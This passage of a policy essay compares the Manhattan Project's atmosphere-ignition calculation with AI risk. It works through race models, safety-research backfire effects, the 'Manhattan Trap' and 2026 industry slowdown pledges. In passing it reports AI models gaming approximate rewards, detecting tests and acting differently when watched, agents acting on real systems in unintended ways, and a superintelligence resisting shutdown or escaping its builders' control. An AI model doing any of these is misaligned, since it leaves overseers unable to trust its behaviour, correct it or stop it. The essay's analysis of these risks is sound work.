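The Manhattan Project did face one danger of this kind. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the atmosphere could burn. Arthur Compton, who was warning his superiors about a German bomb that summer, took this very seriously. He later said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

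Physics could settle whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it mainly as radiation, so the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, deliberately exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure, and still found that the losses were at least 1.6 times the gains. The ratio was that low only at an enormous temperature. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, while the bomb tested in New Mexico contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

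Excellent physicists can still get such calculations wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. But their prediction was a best estimate, whereas the atmosphere calculation used pessimistic assumptions throughout. A 1979 study confirmed that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans.

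The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. The 1946 report contains no such probability, so the figure may be muddled, but it suggests how small a risk he thought was worth taking to beat Hitler. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. His estimate may cover more than loss of control, but it is over 80,000 times the limit Buck reported, and his company is still building more powerful models.

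### Why nobody can do the same calculation for AI

Nobody has a theory of trained AI systems comparable to the physics of nitrogen. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers train models with rewards that only approximate what the developers want, and that capable models often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. Many goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers cannot tell from that behaviour which goal a model has learned.

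Experiments are a weaker substitute for theory in AI than in physics. Leading models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result, whereas nitrogen reacts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The physicists could also assume the worst case for nitrogen because they knew which reactions were possible, but no one can list everything a superintelligence might do.

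Experts are divided. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. James Fearon, who doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence, asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues have a good reply, that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, but neither argument establishes how probable this threat is.

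Unlike the physicists of 1942, AI developers can study weaker systems before they build stronger ones. In 2026, AI agents from leading companies acted on real computer systems in ways their developers had not intended. Amodei argues that such models provide far more evidence about how AI fails than the models of 2023 did (Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*). It is still unclear whether methods that work on a system people can switch off will also work on one that could resist them.

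### How a close race removes caution

Even a developer that knew how to make AI safe might not take the time to do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ builds the AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

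Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below $s - \Delta$. This gives the follower a payoff of almost $s - \Delta$, whereas letting the leader win gives it $s(1-e)$. The follower therefore accepts defeat only if

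$$s(1-e) \ge s - \Delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without being overtaken, so its safety level is $\Delta/e$, or 1 if that is smaller.

| Lead ($\Delta$) | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 would lose to a follower that chose 0.39. The follower would accept a 61% risk of disaster because its expected payoff from losing is zero. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1.

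These leads translate roughly into months. A lead of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still tie with a follower that took none. If complete safety required an extra twelve months of work, the present American lead of about seven months would equal a lead of 0.58, and the risk at full enmity would be 42%. If it required two years, the risk would be 71%. For two American companies a month apart, the risk would be 92% even if safety took only a year.

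Some of the model's assumptions are pessimistic. The team with the highest score always wins, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. Full enmity is also an extreme assumption. But in the different model used by *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), teams adopt dangerously loose restrictions even if they value winning much less than avoiding a catastrophe.

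More competitors increase the risk. If capabilities are random and vary by no more than a team could gain from dropping all precautions, the average risk at full enmity is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If capabilities vary four times as much, the risk with two teams falls to 23%, because large leads become common and dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can increase the risk. In the two-team case with a 67% risk, the risk would fall to 50% if neither team knew anyone's capability, including its own. Real AI competition is closer to the informed version, since anyone can test most leading models. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be more stable, because governments would be less likely to misjudge each other. She is mainly concerned with war between states, so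 both could be right. Openness might make an attack less likely while making each side more willing to cut corners.

### When safer technology raises the risk

More safety research can backfire. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that had been holding back may decide to use it, and the total risk can rise.

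In a made-up example, a government can use an old AI system, which is worth 5 and has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, or a new one, which is worth 15 and has a 20% chance. A disaster counts as a loss of 100. After subtracting the expected loss, the old system is worth $5 - 2 = 3$ and the new one $15 - 20 = -5$, so the government uses the old one. Researchers then halve the new system's chance of disaster to 10%. It is now worth $15 - 10 = 5$, so the government switches, and the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%.

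In this example, the research increases the total risk if it leaves the new system's danger between 2% and 12%, and makes everyone safer if it brings the danger below 2%. Safety research is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the danger enough, but partial progress can be worse than none if it encourages governments to use systems they would otherwise have avoided.

Rendall and colleagues favour sharing safety methods with a rival, since no country wants another to lose control of a superintelligence. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These locks, however, make existing weapons safer, whereas a method for controlling AI might also persuade the rival to build a more powerful system.

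Stafford and colleagues also show that a clear lead is not always safer than a close race. If the two sides are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower may risk building a dangerous system because it has little chance of winning otherwise. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up. A country seven months behind might be in this position, still able to win but only by being reckless.

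### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman think the case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself, because of the risk of losing control as well as the risk of war. The case assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This is unlikely if AI improves gradually, because rivals would keep up or intervene. The advantage therefore depends on very rapid improvement, which would also make control hardest, because methods that worked on one system might fail on a far stronger one a few weeks later.

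In the example of accelerating AI research, a seven-month lead becomes a roughly hundredfold advantage after 18 months. Capability is by then doubling about every 12 days, so the leader would have the least time to check what it was building when its advantage was greatest. If its AI could defeat any other country's armed forces, that AI could presumably defeat the leader's own.

Katzke and Futerman think a long lead would not solve this problem. A rival that expected to lose might attack. It would have less reason to attack if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. They describe war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home as three successive barriers to winning. If a country had an 80% chance of getting past each barrier, its chance of getting past all three would be 51%.

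Rendall and colleagues list a slightly different set of three risks, which are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. Loss of control is new, and winning the race does not remove it. Rendall and colleagues also worry that early success in controlling AI would make governments complacent, as in their view decades without a nuclear war have done.

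The trap is weaker if AI can produce a decisive weapon without superintelligence. Pimpale's plan for a nuclear first strike, for example, relies on cheap engineering over several years, and the AI doing that work might be fairly easy to control. But a slow build-up would give rivals time to respond, so the argument still counts against a race to superintelligence in particular.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. If $p$ is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

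$$10p > 2p + (1-p),$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above about 11%. An agreement would not need perfect inspections to meet that standard.

The result depends mostly on the value of 2 for racing alone, which many supporters of a race would reject. If they thought racing alone was worth 12, they would race even if they were sure that the rival would not.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* is closer to their view. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, an agreement on complete safety would raise the leader's payoff from 0.2 to 1 and the follower's from 0.1 to 0.5. But the follower could cheat by choosing a safety level just under 0.9, win the race and receive a payoff of almost 0.9. The follower gains by cheating because a slightly careless project is only slightly dangerous. Katzke and Futerman's more hopeful conclusion rests on the assumption that any project to build superintelligence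 would be extremely dangerous, which supporters of a race tend to doubt.

### Have leaders spent their lead on safety?

In his case for a democratic lead, Aschenbrenner addresses much of this by arguing that a country that is well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. In the race model, a long lead also allows more caution. But a leader might not use its lead that way, and the record in 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

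The Trump administration treated AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. Abiri argues against trading lasting protections for leads that rivals erase within months. He also disputes that regulation slows companies much, and notes that some firms say clear rules help them. If he is right, safety work takes less time than the race model suggests, and even a short lead could leave time for a good deal of it.

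Some companies have held back products. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld their code-breaking methods. These decisions probably reduced the harm that outsiders could do. But a company that delays a release can keep improving the model internally, so it gives up some revenue but little of its lead. The decisions are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop developing a model it might not be able to control.

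The companies came closer to promising this on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", as Amodei had proposed. Amodei said he did not mean halting training, and The Business Times found it unclear how far any of the companies would go.

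There were reasons for doubt. Two Anthropic employees had recently resigned over safety, and one of them said AI companies were "underinvesting" in it. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk. This is longer than the American lead, so it would probably require China to slow down too. His plan ends with global agreements, but it also includes strict limits on chip exports (Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*). China might see that combination much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

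A shorter pause faces a different problem. The seven-month lead belongs to the United States, and no single company can rely on it. A laboratory that stopped for six months would still be ahead of China or close to it, but American competitors would overtake it within weeks. The companies could agree to pause together, though antitrust law might forbid it. Congress could remove both obstacles by requiring the same safety checks of every American developer, but Trump opposes a slowdown.
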